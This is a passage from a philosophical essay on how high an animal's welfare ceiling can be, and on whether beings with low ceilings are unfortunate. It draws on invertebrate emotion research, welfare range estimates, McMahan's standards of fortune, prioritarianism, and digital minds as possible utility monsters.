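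| Desire theory, sum | Only the satisfaction of present wants; new ones can always raise the sum | Only through the new or stronger wants they bring |
| Desire theory, proportion | Everything, once the being has all it wants | No, for a being that already has all it wants |
| Desire theory, absence of frustration | Everything, once no want is frustrated, even if the being has no wants | No, and they may bring new frustrations |
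| Objective list, the same for every subject | The goods within the being's present reach | Yes, though perhaps only where the rest of the life gives them a point |
| Objective list, different for different kinds | The goods on the list for that kind | Only if the change also alters which list applies |
| Nature-fulfilment | Functioning well as the kind of thing it is | No, though Korsgaard thinks more can be at stake for a more unified self |
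| Equal capacity across species (Višak) | Welfare at each moment, at the same level for all | No, but a longer life does |

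## How well an invertebrate's life can go: the evidence

On nearly every theory of welfare, feelings affect how well an animal's life goes, and on hedonism nothing else does. A bee's welfare ceiling therefore depends largely on whether bees feel pleasure and how intense it can be. Biologists have studied the first question much more than the second, and pain much more than pleasure.

### Whether invertebrates feel anything

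The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, signed by a large group of scientists and philosophers in 2024, states that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in insects, cephalopod molluscs such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and shrimp. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) think that several lines of evidence make it increasingly probable that insects have some subjective experience, though nobody can prove it. In *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) set consciousness aside and ask whether invertebrates have states that work like emotions, in that they outlast their cause, grow with its strength and carry over into other behaviour. They conclude that insects seem to have the core components of such states.

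Most of the evidence concerns bad states. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, cut off or burned one foot of anaesthetised black garden ants, and only anaesthetised and handled others. They then put the ants on a plate that slowly grew hotter. Four days after the procedure, ants with an amputation began to walk faster at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so at 38 °C. Burned ants fit this pattern less well because they did not speed up until 40 °C. Sensitivity that lasts for days is harder to explain as a reflex than a leg jerking away from heat.

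Crustaceans and molluscs show similar signs. Crayfish given electric shocks avoid the exposed arms of a maze, and Baciadonna and colleagues describe how a drug for human anxiety removes this effect. The neurobiologist Robyn Crook (2021) injected octopuses with dilute acid, and they then avoided a chamber they had previously liked. They also came to prefer a chamber where a local anaesthetic had taken effect, but uninjured octopuses did not.

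Some behaviour that looks like misery can occur without feeling. Many animals stop trying to escape after repeated shocks that they cannot avoid, which psychologists call learned helplessness. Chittka and colleagues point out that experimenters have produced it in headless cockroaches. It is harder to rule out feeling in intact cockroaches. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* reports that gabapentin, a drug that dulls pain responses in vertebrates, also changes how hissing cockroaches react to heat. The review treats cockroach pain as unresolved and recommends precaution.

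### Signs of good states

Experiments on pain mainly provide evidence about how badly an invertebrate's life can go. The best evidence about how well it can go comes from bumblebees.

Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, built an arena in which bees walked along a clear path from their nest to sugar water and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls were fixed to the floor on the other. The bees could reach the food without touching any of them. Over 18 days, for three hours a day, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times, with one bee accounting for 117 of those. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two sides about equally often, but afterwards they made 1,467 visits to the loose balls and 952 to the fixed ones.

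The bees never tried to feed from the balls, and the males never tried to mate with them. The bees also didn't seem to be clearing a path, because they rolled balls in various directions, including towards the path. To find out whether rolling was rewarding in itself, the experimenters sent another 42 bees to their food through a blue chamber and a yellow one in turn, only one of which held balls. When the bees later chose between the two chambers, both now empty, they tended to pick the colour of the one that had held balls. They also generally preferred yellow, and the effect of the balls was statistically significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.026).

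If rolling a ball is rewarding, food and sex are not the only goods in a bee's life. Other invertebrates' lives may include similar goods. Some fruit flies climb again and again onto a small carousel. When Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson (1999) gave eight octopuses a floating bottle, two repeatedly blew it around the tank with jets of water.

An earlier experiment from the bumblebee laboratory tested for something like optimism. The bees learned that a cylinder under a card of one colour, on one side of an arena, held sugar water, while a cylinder under a card of another colour, on the other side, held plain water. The experimenters then showed them cards whose colours and positions fell between those two. In the entrance tunnel, half of the 24 bees had just found a drop of much stronger sugar water, less than a twentieth of what a bee's stomach holds. Those bees entered the cylinder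 under the middle card sooner than the others. In a further test, a padded trap held each of 35 bees for three seconds, as a crab spider might, and the bees that had drunk the drop went back to feeding sooner. A drug that blocks the brain chemical dopamine removed both effects.

People in a good mood also tend to expect the best from ambiguous situations, which is why researchers use such tests to study animals' moods. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers the simpler explanation that an unexpected sweet drop raises a bee's appetite and so makes it less choosy. The original experimenters had partly anticipated this explanation, and found that bees given the drop did not fly faster and were no quicker to approach colours unlike any in their training.

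A different objection comes from learning theory. A bee that has learned to avoid green will also avoid similar colours. Caroline Strang and Felicity Muth proposed that the surprise drop narrows the range of colours the bee avoids, so that it accepts turquoise sooner without expecting more from it. When they trained bees in ways that left little avoidance of similar colours, the drop made no difference. Baciadonna and colleagues take the result seriously, although Baciadonna helped run the original experiment. Chittka also took part in that experiment. He and his co-authors reply that motivation is itself a mental state, and that later work comparing the explanations still favours an emotion-like bias.

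That reply helps show that bees have minds, but does less to show that they have pleasures. Having a stronger appetite is a different mental state from feeling better, and on a hedonist theory only feeling better would raise a bee's welfare. The dopamine result does not settle the matter either, because many neuroscientists think dopamine drives wanting more than enjoyment.

Researchers have since used the same kind of test to study whether good moods spread. In *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025), bees that had met a recently rewarded bee landed on ambiguous flowers sooner, and more often, than bees that had not. According to the science site Refractor, a 30-second meeting was enough, and the effect disappeared in complete darkness, where the bees could touch but not see each other. *Shared feelings?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, counts it as evidence that bees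 have emotional states and can pass them on. However, the bees might have passed on appetite rather than mood.

All of these experiments test whether the animals are in a good state. The sugar experiment used one size of drop, so it doesn't show whether ten drops, or a drop ten times as sweet, would have put the bees in an even better state.

### Putting numbers on the range

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* is the best-known attempt to estimate invertebrates' welfare ranges. It covers eleven farmed species, including bees, shrimp, black soldier flies and silkworms. The estimates compare how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be with how intense a person's can be, with the human range set at 1. They assume that hedonism is true and that an animal's best state is as far above neutral as its worst is below it.

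The researchers listed several dozen traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as play, anxiety-like behaviour and flexible learning. They used published studies to judge how likely each species was to have each trait, then used several models to turn those judgements into a range. The simplest model counts traits. Suppose a person has all 80 traits on a list and an insect probably has 20. The insect's range is then 20/80 = 0.25. If there is a 30% chance that the insect feels anything, the adjusted range is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

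*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives the adjusted results for a version of the estimates that also takes account of numbers of neurons:

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.856 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.449 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.029 | 0.190 | 1.095 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
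| Silkworms | 0 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.068 |

The spread of the estimates matters more than their central values. A shrimp's welfare range might be zero, or it might be wider than a person's. Bees have a higher median estimate than shrimp, but shrimp have a higher mean because a few of their possible values are so high. Quoting a single figure from the table therefore involves a choice about how to treat those high values.

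The adjusted figures also combine the chance that an animal feels anything with how much it feels if it does. This is sensible for a charity dividing its budget, but less useful for estimating a ceiling. The same document gives black soldier flies an average probability of sentience of 0.294. If the two uncertainties are independent, dividing the adjusted figure of 0.044 by 0.294 gives an average welfare range of about 0.15 for a fly that does feel, more than three times the adjusted figure. A fly therefore either has no welfare or probably has a much wider range than the adjusted figure.

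Counting traits can inflate the scores of the simplest animals. When the researchers thought a species likely lacked a trait, they still assigned a probability between 0 and 0.25 that it had the trait, which averages 0.125. An animal judged likely to lack each of the 80 traits would therefore score 80 × 0.125 = 10, an eighth of the human range. Perhaps partly for this reason, the project treated adult insects as the limiting case and included silkworms, which are larvae, mainly to see what the model implied.

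Other methods give very different answers. A honey bee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. If welfare range were proportional to neuron count, a bee's would be roughly 0.00001, several thousand times smaller than the median in the table. But there is no good reason to expect strict proportion, since many neurons in a large brain control a large body or handle fine detail in vision. Nobody has measured how happy a bee can be, so Rethink Priorities' estimates are better evidence of what certain judgements about traits imply than of a bee's actual capacity for welfare.

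### Whether simple feelings are weak feelings

In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) asks which dimensions of an animal's consciousness affect how well or badly its life can go. He uses the five dimensions proposed by Jonathan Birch and colleagues: how rich the animal's perception is, how rich its good and bad feelings are, how unified its experience is at one time, how unified it is across time, and how far the animal is aware of itself.

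He adds intensity, which the scheme does not mention explicitly, and thinks it probably matters most. He thinks it also very likely matters how many good or bad feelings an animal can have at once, how fast its experience runs, and whether it can relive the past and imagine the future. He is less sure about self-awareness and perception that feels neither good nor bad.

Some of these features could favour small animals. People see a light that flickers more than about 60 times a second as steady, but a tsetse fly can detect flicker at up to 145 times a second. If experience ran at the same rate as vision, the fly would live through 145/60, or about 2.4, subjective minutes for every minute of ours. Dung warns that the speed of vision does not translate directly into the speed of experience. He also considers whether an octopus, whose arms act with some independence, might have several streams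 of experience, each with its own welfare. He concludes there is a real chance that some animals have a capacity for welfare as great as a person's, or greater.

Dung's scheme also helps separate two arguments for a low ceiling in simple animals. The first is about fine grading: a brain can use different levels of pleasure only if it can tell them apart, and a small nervous system with noisy signals may distinguish only a few. An insect with few options to choose between may not need more. The second is about intensity: very strong feelings put an animal at a disadvantage by taking over its attention, so natural selection might have favoured them only in animals that need a powerful motive to override other plans.

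The argument about grading doesn't show how intense a bee's feelings can be. Suppose one bee has four levels of pleasure worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 units, and another has four worth 0, 30, 60 and 90. Both bees' feelings are graded equally coarsely, but the second bee's ceiling is thirty times as high.

Having few feelings at once is a better reason to expect a low ceiling. If a bee can enjoy only one thing at a time, at a strength of 10, while a person can enjoy five things at once at that strength, the person's best moment is worth 50 and the bee's 10. This assumes that simultaneous pleasures add up, but in people they often compete for attention. Someone intensely enjoying a piece of music may not notice the taste of their wine.

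The opposing view holds that simple feelings can be as strong as complex ones. A cluster headache is among the worst pains people know, and feeling it requires no ideas. Dung similarly argues that sadness can be numbing without being complex. Rethink Priorities included a model on which simple minds feel more intensely because they have less thought to dilute the feeling. The headache and sadness examples show that a feeling can be intense without being complicated, but they come from human brains, so they don't show that a brain with a million neurons can produce such a feeling. We don't know what makes a feeling intense in any nervous system, so a bee's best moment could be faint or overwhelming.

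### What preference tests measure

One way to judge how well an animal's life can go might be to measure how much it wants things. In a preference test, an experimenter offers an animal two options and records which it chooses or where it spends its time. Vorjans and colleagues ran such tests on the same species of ant used in the injury experiment. Given a choice between a floor at room temperature and one at 32 °C, uninjured ants spent about 55% of their time on the warmer floor. When the warmer floor was at 38 °C, they spent only about 39% of their time there. An ant does better with some warmth, but it starts to avoid heat at some point below 38 °C.

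Experimenters can also measure what an animal will give up or endure to get something. Georgia Mason and colleagues (2001) made farmed mink push weighted doors to reach various comforts, and the mink worked hardest for a pool to swim in. Hungry goldfish will return to a feeding place where they have received shocks, though less often when the shocks are stronger. Such tests do not measure pleasure directly. A starving animal will do almost anything for food, but it may mainly gain relief.

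When an animal's demand for something levels off, it may have had enough, as when a bee with a full stomach has no immediate use for more nectar. But it may also be tired, have something more urgent to do, or have changed in what it responds to. The ball-rolling experiments illustrate the last possibility. Bees rolled most when they were between three and seven days old. To check whether they had simply lost interest in the balls, Galpayage Dona and colleagues introduced balls to bees of different ages. Bees at most three days old at the start rolled an average of 11 times over the experiment, while those more than ten days old averaged 4, though the balls were just as new to them, so more balls, or newer ones, would probably do little for an old bee.

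None of this evidence shows how high the ceiling is. Dung explains that an animal acts on whichever of its preferences is strongest at the time, so its behaviour depends only on their relative strength. If a bee wants nectar at strength 2 and warmth at strength 1, it goes for the nectar. If all its wants were three times as strong, these two would be at 6 and 3, and it would still go for the nectar. Two bees could therefore make the same choices all their lives while one enjoyed everything three times as much.

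The optimism test has the same limit, because a bee that goes straight to every ambiguous flower cannot score any higher, however good it feels. Dung hopes that neuroscientists will eventually measure the separate features of an experience, but they would need to know which brain activity corresponds to intensity in animals as different as bees and people.

### When the supply has no limit

Preference tests usually offer things in natural amounts. A benefactor with unlimited means could offer far more, and animals can respond badly to that.

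In Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny, with small dents in their wing cases. The bottles were also brown and shiny, but larger, with rows of small bumps that caught the light. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on the ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. The males did not leave unless someone removed them, and one stayed even while ants were biting its exposed genitals.

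Ethologists call such objects supernormal stimuli, because an animal responds to them more strongly than to the natural thing. The beetle responds to a few features that only female beetles had until people littered the roadside. An upper limit on this response would not have been useful, because there were no giant females. Within the range of things that beetles used to meet, more of those features meant a better mate, but this is not true beyond that range.

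Electrodes can reward an animal without any outside object. James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) found that rats would press a lever repeatedly to send a small current into certain parts of their own brains. Olds later recorded thousands of presses an hour. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes in some other areas slowed down after several hours. Pavel Balaban and colleagues found similar behavior in land snails, using a rod that delivered a current when the snails touched it. The snails touched the rod more often if the current went to a part of the brain involved in mating, and less often if it went to a part involved in withdrawal.

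In an experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), rats had one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they did not eat enough to stay alive. This result depended partly on the time limit. When Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave rats access to stimulation day and night for up to three weeks, the rats settled, after an initial burst of pressing, into a routine that left time for eating, sleeping and grooming.

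An animal's pursuit of something can harm it by crowding out its other needs, especially those with weaker or slower signals. A benefactor with unlimited means could prevent much of this harm by feeding the rat through a tube and keeping the ants off the beetle. If the current felt wonderful, a hedonist would then have to say that the rat was living very well, perhaps near its ceiling, and that its appetite for the lever had been a good guide to its welfare.

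It is doubtful that the stimulation feels wonderful. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it. When rats taste sugar, they lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically, which he takes as signs of liking. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) found that stimulating the hypothalamus could make rats eat much more without making them show more of these signs. If the lever works in the same way, the rat may be pressing for something it hardly enjoys. More current would then give the animal more of what it pursues without making it feel much better.

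Baciadonna and colleagues suggest looking for signs of liking in bees, which have no facial muscles but move their tongues and antennae differently in response to different smells. Such signs would be more useful to someone trying to benefit bees than another measure of how hard bees will work. For now, most evidence about what bees enjoy comes from what they approach, return to or accept quickly, but a bottle or an electrode can also produce these behaviours.

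### The best life for a bee

A benefactor who left a bumblebee's capacities and wants as they are would start with the goods that bees seek under ordinary conditions. The bee would have plenty of nectar and pollen within a short flight, a nest at a comfortable temperature, no parasites, and no crab spiders waiting on the flowers. It would also have loose objects to roll in its first week, and the company of other well-fed bees in enough light to see them.

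The benefactor should probably leave the bee some foraging to do rather than pile all its food beside the nest, because handling flowers may be rewarding in itself, as rolling a ball seems to be. The sugar experiment also suggests that surprise matters. The bees were used to 30% sugar water and received a drop at 60%. A bee that drank the stronger solution every day would presumably come to expect it, so an ordinary diet with occasional rich finds might be better than a constantly rich one.

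Food, warmth and safety are the best-supported items on this list, because they keep a bee healthy and benefit it on almost any theory on which bees have welfare. The case for providing objects to roll is reasonably strong. The evidence that company benefits a bee comes from a few experiments whose results can be explained in other ways. The right number of surprises is a guess, and so is the assumption that the bee feels any of this.

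The estimate of how good such a life would be is the most speculative of all. It hardly affects how a benefactor should treat an unaltered bee, because the same flowers and warm nest would be best for the bee whether its pleasures were faint or intense. But how much the bee could gain from a different kind of mind depends heavily on how good that life would be.

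## Whether a simple being is badly off because its ceiling is low

Even a bee with a perfect summer may have very little welfare by human standards, and someone might pity it. According to a story in McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart felt this way about his cat. If he found it asleep in his favourite armchair, he left it there out of pity that it was a cat and not a person.

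Most people think it is a mistake to pity a simple being because its ceiling is low. McMahan agrees that a dog has a fairly low level of welfare, and that a person at that level would be very badly off. But the dog may be flourishing, in the sense that it has a good life for a dog. McMahan therefore distinguishes a being's level of welfare from its fortune, which is how that level compares with some standard, though the right standard is hard to find.

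If bees are unfortunate to have such low ceilings, a benefactor who gave them new minds would be rescuing them from a bad condition. Otherwise, the new minds would be a gift to creatures that were already doing well. The question also matters for justice, because many people think that the badly off have a special claim to help.

### The comparison with disabled people

McMahan (1996) is mainly about people born with cognitive disabilities so severe that, by his description, they lack self-consciousness and hardly respond to anyone around them. He asks whether they are badly off in a way that dogs with similar capacities are not. Some of the paper's terms for these people are now offensive. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) instead uses the term "radically cognitively limited".

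Many people objected to comparing severely disabled people with animals, as well as to the words used. At a conference, someone asked McMahan what such work could achieve except to promote an "ethics of exclusion". McMahan accepts that the comparison can be painful for disabled people and their relatives, and that it could lead to worse treatment of people who have often suffered neglect and cruelty. Part of his answer is that philosophers first made the comparison to help animals. They assumed that nobody may sacrifice a severely disabled person for someone else's benefit, and asked why it should then be acceptable to kill a chimpanzee with similar or greater capacities.

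This answer does not remove the worry, because McMahan also concludes in the 1996 paper that the moral limits on how people may treat the most severely disabled are in some respects weaker than most people think. He apologised there to their relatives for the pain his arguments would cause, but did not withdraw the conclusion.

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay doubts that any human being has the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, quotes her suggestion that nobody can say this of a particular person with any certainty. He replies that human brains develop in many ways, and that it would be surprising if none fell between those of infants who lack any capacity for consciousness and those of people who can think better than any ape. This makes it likely that people with capacities like an animal's exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably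 identify them. A doctor who mistakes an inability to communicate for an inability to understand will judge a person's ceiling to be far lower than it is.

### Four standards for fortune

Most people seem to judge whether a being is badly off by the norm for its species. The simplest version of this standard counts a being as unfortunate if it has much less welfare than others of its species. But this implies that hardly anyone was unfortunate in the times when nearly everyone's life was short and brutal. McMahan therefore considers a better version, which compares a being's welfare with the levels that the normal capacities of its species make possible. By this standard, a contented dog is doing well, while a person with the same welfare is doing badly.

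McMahan's main counterexample to the species norm is a chimpanzee genetically engineered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. After some years, this "Superchimp" suffers brain damage that reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. The species norm implies that it is no more unfortunate than they are. McMahan thinks it is clearly more unfortunate, just as a child would be after a similar loss.

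In a second version of the case, the enhanced chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. The norm for the species rises, so the ordinary chimpanzees become unfortunate, although their lives haven't changed. Calling the enhanced animals a new species doesn't avoid this result. If a large inherited improvement can create a new species, so can a large inherited impairment, and some disabled people would then not be human.

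McMahan next tries comparing a being's welfare with what it could have had if it had started life with the highest capacities possible for that individual. A dog could not have been much cleverer than it is, but someone whose disability resulted from an accident in the womb could have had far greater capacities, and so is unfortunate by this standard. Genetic disabilities are harder to assess this way, because different genes might have produced a different person. If so, of two people with the same disability, one could count as unfortunate and the other not, merely because their disabilities had different causes.

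Enhancement raises a further problem for this standard. If genetic engineers can enhance an embryo without replacing it with a different individual, then every dog could have had a mind like the Superchimp's, and every human being could have had a better mind too. The standard would then count everyone as unfortunate, so McTaggart would have been right to pity himself as well as his cat.

The third standard is the highest capacity for welfare that a being has actually reached. McMahan imagines that a stroke leaves Bertrand Russell with the welfare of a contented dog. This seems worse for Russell than it would be for a man who had never been very bright. Comparing each man with his own peak explains the difference, and also why the injured Superchimp is unfortunate. But the standard fails for an infant whose brain damage prevents any further mental development. The child has never had greater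 capacities, so even as an adult it would count as doing as well as it ever could.

To include the infant, McMahan adds the capacities that a being had the native potential to develop. He prefers this standard, but he raises four objections to it and admits that he cannot answer them all.

The first case concerns two infants with the same limited capacities and prospects. One has suffered brain damage, while the other was born that way. The standard implies that only the first is unfortunate, which seems arbitrary. McMahan defends this result by saying that if doctors could help only one of them, it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other. Many people will disagree, since treatment would give both children the same life.

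Another objection is that it seems worse to lose capacities, as Russell did, than to lose only the potential for them. McMahan responds by giving more weight to a shortfall from capacities that a being has actually had. A healthy baby raises a different problem, because its welfare is far below its potential and yet it is not unfortunate. McMahan distinguishes failing to fulfil one's potential from not yet having had the chance to.

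McMahan cannot answer the objection that it is unclear what counts as native potential. Every child needs care and teaching to develop normally, so potential must include some things that require outside help. If a drug supplies a chemical that someone's brain lacks, it seems to bring out abilities that were already there. Grafting in new brain tissue seems to add something new, but a treatment that stimulates the brain to grow more tissue could be described either way. McMahan finds no principled way to separate the two kinds of case.

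Whether a simple being with an unlimited benefactor is badly off depends on what counts as its potential. If potential includes whatever a being could become while remaining the same individual, a bee may have the potential for enormous welfare, which would make every ordinary bee terribly unfortunate. If it includes only what bees can develop without new brain tissue, a healthy bee in a good meadow already has almost all the welfare it could have.

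McMahan's judgments about gaining and losing capacities suggest that a simple being is not badly off just because its ceiling is low. He thinks that Russell's stroke is a catastrophe, but that it is no misfortune never to have had powers beyond one's kind. People are not unfortunate because they are not gods, even though it would be good to become a higher being. A benefactor who wants to give the bee as much welfare as possible can accept all of this, because the argument for remaking the bee doesn't depend on its being badly off.

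Enhancing a being also changes the standard for judging its later welfare. Suppose a bee has 0.9 units of welfare out of a possible 1, and a benefactor enhances it so that it has 5 out of a possible 10. Its welfare has risen more than fivefold, but it has gone from 90% of its capacity to 50%. If the bee later loses its new powers, it will have the same life as before but will now be unfortunate. Likewise, the Superchimp's contented last years are a misfortune only because someone enhanced it earlier.

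### Whether species should still count

In *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, Grau (2015) defends a role for the species norm. Grau does not find it arbitrary to think that a child reduced to a chimpanzee's level is deprived in a way that the injured Superchimp is not. If falling short of the species norm is only one way of being unfortunate, the Superchimp can still be unfortunate because it has lost powers it once had. The child is unfortunate in both ways, and Grau is inclined to think this makes the child worse off.

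Grau also accepts the result that McMahan finds absurd in the second version of the case. If genetic engineering had made nearly everyone far more intelligent, it would be natural to think that a child born with today's ordinary intelligence was deprived.

A related example in the 1996 paper may explain why this is easier to believe about people than about chimpanzees. McMahan says that someone who wakes up to find everyone else much cleverer is unfortunate, partly because the others are likely to leave them behind and partly because people compare themselves with groups they identify with. Members of an isolated colony on another planet might not feel unfortunate on hearing that everyone on Earth had become cleverer. Chimpanzees do not identify with a group in this way, and presumably bees do not either, so cleverer bees would not make an ordinary bee's life unfortunate unless they took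 its food.

However, an infant with a severe disability, whose misfortune Grau wants to recognise, may not identify with a group either. Grau relies on philosophers such as Cora Diamond, who argues that someone who never has the use of reason still has a human life to lead, and that lacking reason can be a terrible fate. Grau also points out that McMahan's later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, allows comparisons with other persons, and with smaller groups such as a nation or social class. If those comparisons are legitimate, it is hard to see why comparing someone with other human beings is not.

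Ross (2020), in *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, concludes that neither the species norm nor McMahan's later version of the potential standard explains every judgment people want it to explain. The species norm fails in the Superchimp cases, and McMahan's standard cannot explain why a severely disabled person is unfortunate and a dog is not. Grau's combination of the two explains more of these judgments, but accepting it requires accepting that ordinary chimpanzees could become unfortunate because others had improved. Both standards imply that a healthy bee among ordinary bees is not badly off.

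### Priority to the worst off

Many people think that the distribution of welfare matters as well as the total. Egalitarians want to reduce inequality, and prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. If both judge who is worse off by level of welfare, they should give mice and bees priority over almost every human. Peter Vallentyne, who argued that people might one day have to enhance such animals, called this result the "Problematic Conclusion", as Faria explains in *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*.

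Vallentyne proposed that justice should distribute fortune, which he measures by comparing welfare with cognitive capacities. In the earlier example, the mouse has 9 units of welfare out of a possible 10, and the unlucky person has 10 out of a possible 100. The mouse is at 90% of its capacity and the person is at 10%, so the person now has priority. There is also no longer an egalitarian reason to give the mouse a better mind, since its fortune is already high.

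Faria objects that Vallentyne's proposal treats people with severe cognitive disabilities unfairly. If two people both have 40 units of welfare, but one could have at most 50 and the other at most 100, the first is at 80% of their maximum and the second at 40%. The proposal would give priority to the second person, who has greater abilities, although neither has a better life than the other. The same problem arises between people who differ only in how clever they are. A rule that everyone above some level of ability counts equally would avoid this, but Faria knows of no non-arbitrary way to set that level. The proposal seems especially implausible for suffering, since it is hard to believe that someone in agony has a weaker claim to relief if they could never have been a good mathematician.

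Kagan would instead rely on animals' lower moral status. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, quotes Kagan's complaint that if mice and people had equal status, governments would have to shift resources to mice, perhaps by leaving out expensive cheese for them. Kagan finds this absurd, as he does the idea that there is anything wrong with mice being worse off than people. If mice have a lower status, the acceptable level of welfare for a mouse can be lower too.

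The policy on cheese does not follow as easily as Kagan suggests. Crummett points out that beings with greater capacities can probably both flourish more and suffer more, so the worst-off people may be worse off than any mouse. People can also gain much more from help. So even someone who gives extra weight to the worse off might spend the money on people if mice can get only a little cheese from it.

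Crummett's main argument concerns elves, who in fantasy stories often have minds like ours but live for centuries. Readers do not usually think that the elves' society should heavily favour humans to make up for their short lives. An elf philosopher could use Kagan's reasoning to conclude that humans must have a lower moral status. Crummett instead explains the readers' view by saying that people care less about natural inequalities than about those someone has caused. If people are right to care less, the gap between people and mice is no cause for concern even if both have the same status. If they are wrong, Kagan should put less trust in the intuition that this gap is acceptable.

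This explanation is less reassuring if people can raise a mouse's ceiling at will. The gap would still have a natural origin, but it would continue only because people chose to leave it, much as they might choose not to treat an inherited disease.

Some philosophers accept priority for animals. Horta (2016), in *Egalitarianism and Animals*, argues that egalitarians should give priority to animals' interests because animals are worse off. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, rejects the claim that equal status would demand too much of people.

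McMahan avoids the Problematic Conclusion in a different way, by limiting who can have claims of justice. On his view, a being has such claims only if it has certain mental capacities, which he thinks most animals lack. A mouse therefore can't have a right in justice to acquire those capacities, since it would already need them to have the right. Kindness could still be a reason to enhance it. But the argument also implies that the most severely disabled people have no claims of justice, and many people would reject the argument rather than accept that.

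### When small benefits can compete with large ones

Even if bees are not badly off, we still have to decide how to weigh a bee's interests against a person's. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) asks whether benefits to enough animals with very low ceilings could matter more than saving one human life. Lohmar defines a low-welfare species as one whose range of lifetime welfare is smaller than ours by at least several orders of magnitude.

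The argument against the animals starts from the common judgment that saving one life is better than curing any number of mild headaches. An obvious explanation is that a tiny benefit to one individual never counts against a vastly larger benefit to another. If so, helping any number of bees could not outweigh saving a human life, since the most that anyone can do for a bee is tiny by comparison.

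Lohmar replies by imagining a species whose welfare range is so large that ours is tiny beside it. The same principle would then require people to save one member of that species before any number of human beings. Lohmar finds this clearly wrong, even if one such life is worth more than a million human lives. A threshold that counts human benefits but not bees' benefits is open to the same objection, since the larger species could just as easily set the threshold above anything that can happen to a human being.

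Lohmar also argues from fairness. Money can nearly always go towards saving a human life. If human lives always came first, it would be wrong to spend anything on low-welfare animals, however many it could help. It might even be wrong to spend a minute letting a bee out of a room, since such minutes could add up to enough time to help a person. A further argument appeals to empathy. A bee's best experiences may be faint compared with ours, but they are the best it will ever have, and it has only one life.

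Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The argument from empathy requires people to take up a point of view that a bee may not have, as Lohmar admits. The argument from fairness will not persuade McMahan, who thinks that animals have no claims of justice. The argument from the imaginary species is harder to answer, because anyone who says that bees can never compete with us has to explain why we could compete with that species.

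Lohmar's tentative solution is to compare benefits both absolutely, by how much welfare each provides, and relatively, by how large each is for the individual who receives it. A benefit can compete if it is large enough by either comparison. Suppose the best possible life is worth 1 unit for a bee, 10,000 for a person and 100 million for a member of the imaginary species, and that curing a headache is also worth 1 unit. Saving a life provides nearly all the welfare in it.

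| Smaller or competing benefit | Other benefit | Absolute size compared with the other | Relative size compared with the other | Can enough of them outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a person's headache | Saving a person's life | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | No |
| Curing a person's headache | Saving a bee's life | 1 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| Saving a bee's life | Saving a person's life | 0.0001 | 1 | Yes |
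| Saving a person's life | Saving a member of the imaginary species | 0.0001 | 1 | Yes |

The second row shows why Lohmar keeps the absolute comparison. By relative size alone, saving one bee would matter more than sparing the whole human population a headache. A "yes" in the table means only that some number would be enough, not that a bee's life counts as much as a person's. The number of bees might have to be enormous.

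The standard for measuring a benefit's relative size is less clear. It could be the individual's welfare range, its actual welfare or, as Lohmar suggests in a footnote, whatever standard turns out to determine fortune. Lohmar tentatively excludes radical enhancement from a species' range unless the technology is available. If it became available, a summer of nectar might become a small benefit for a bee, because the bee could have had much more.

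### A ceiling that keeps rising

The imaginary species is a mild version of Nozick's utility monster. Nozick used the monster to argue against utilitarianism, because a theory that cares only about total welfare seems to require everyone to give the monster everything. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the problem real and that other moral theories would face it too. For example, if a society pays a basic income according to need, minds that gain more from the money could have the stronger claim to it.

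Digital minds might gain more from resources than people do in several ways besides feeling more intense pleasure. They might need less energy. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They might also think thousands of times faster than people, so that one could live through thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. And because software is easy to copy, a population of digital minds could quickly outnumber humanity.

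A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses one being that outweighs people with many beings that together outweigh them. The distinction matters to a benefactor who wants to help a single bee. Making a million copies of a remade bee would create much welfare, but most of it would belong to the copies. Running the remade bee's mind faster would give more life to the original bee, if the two are still the same bee.

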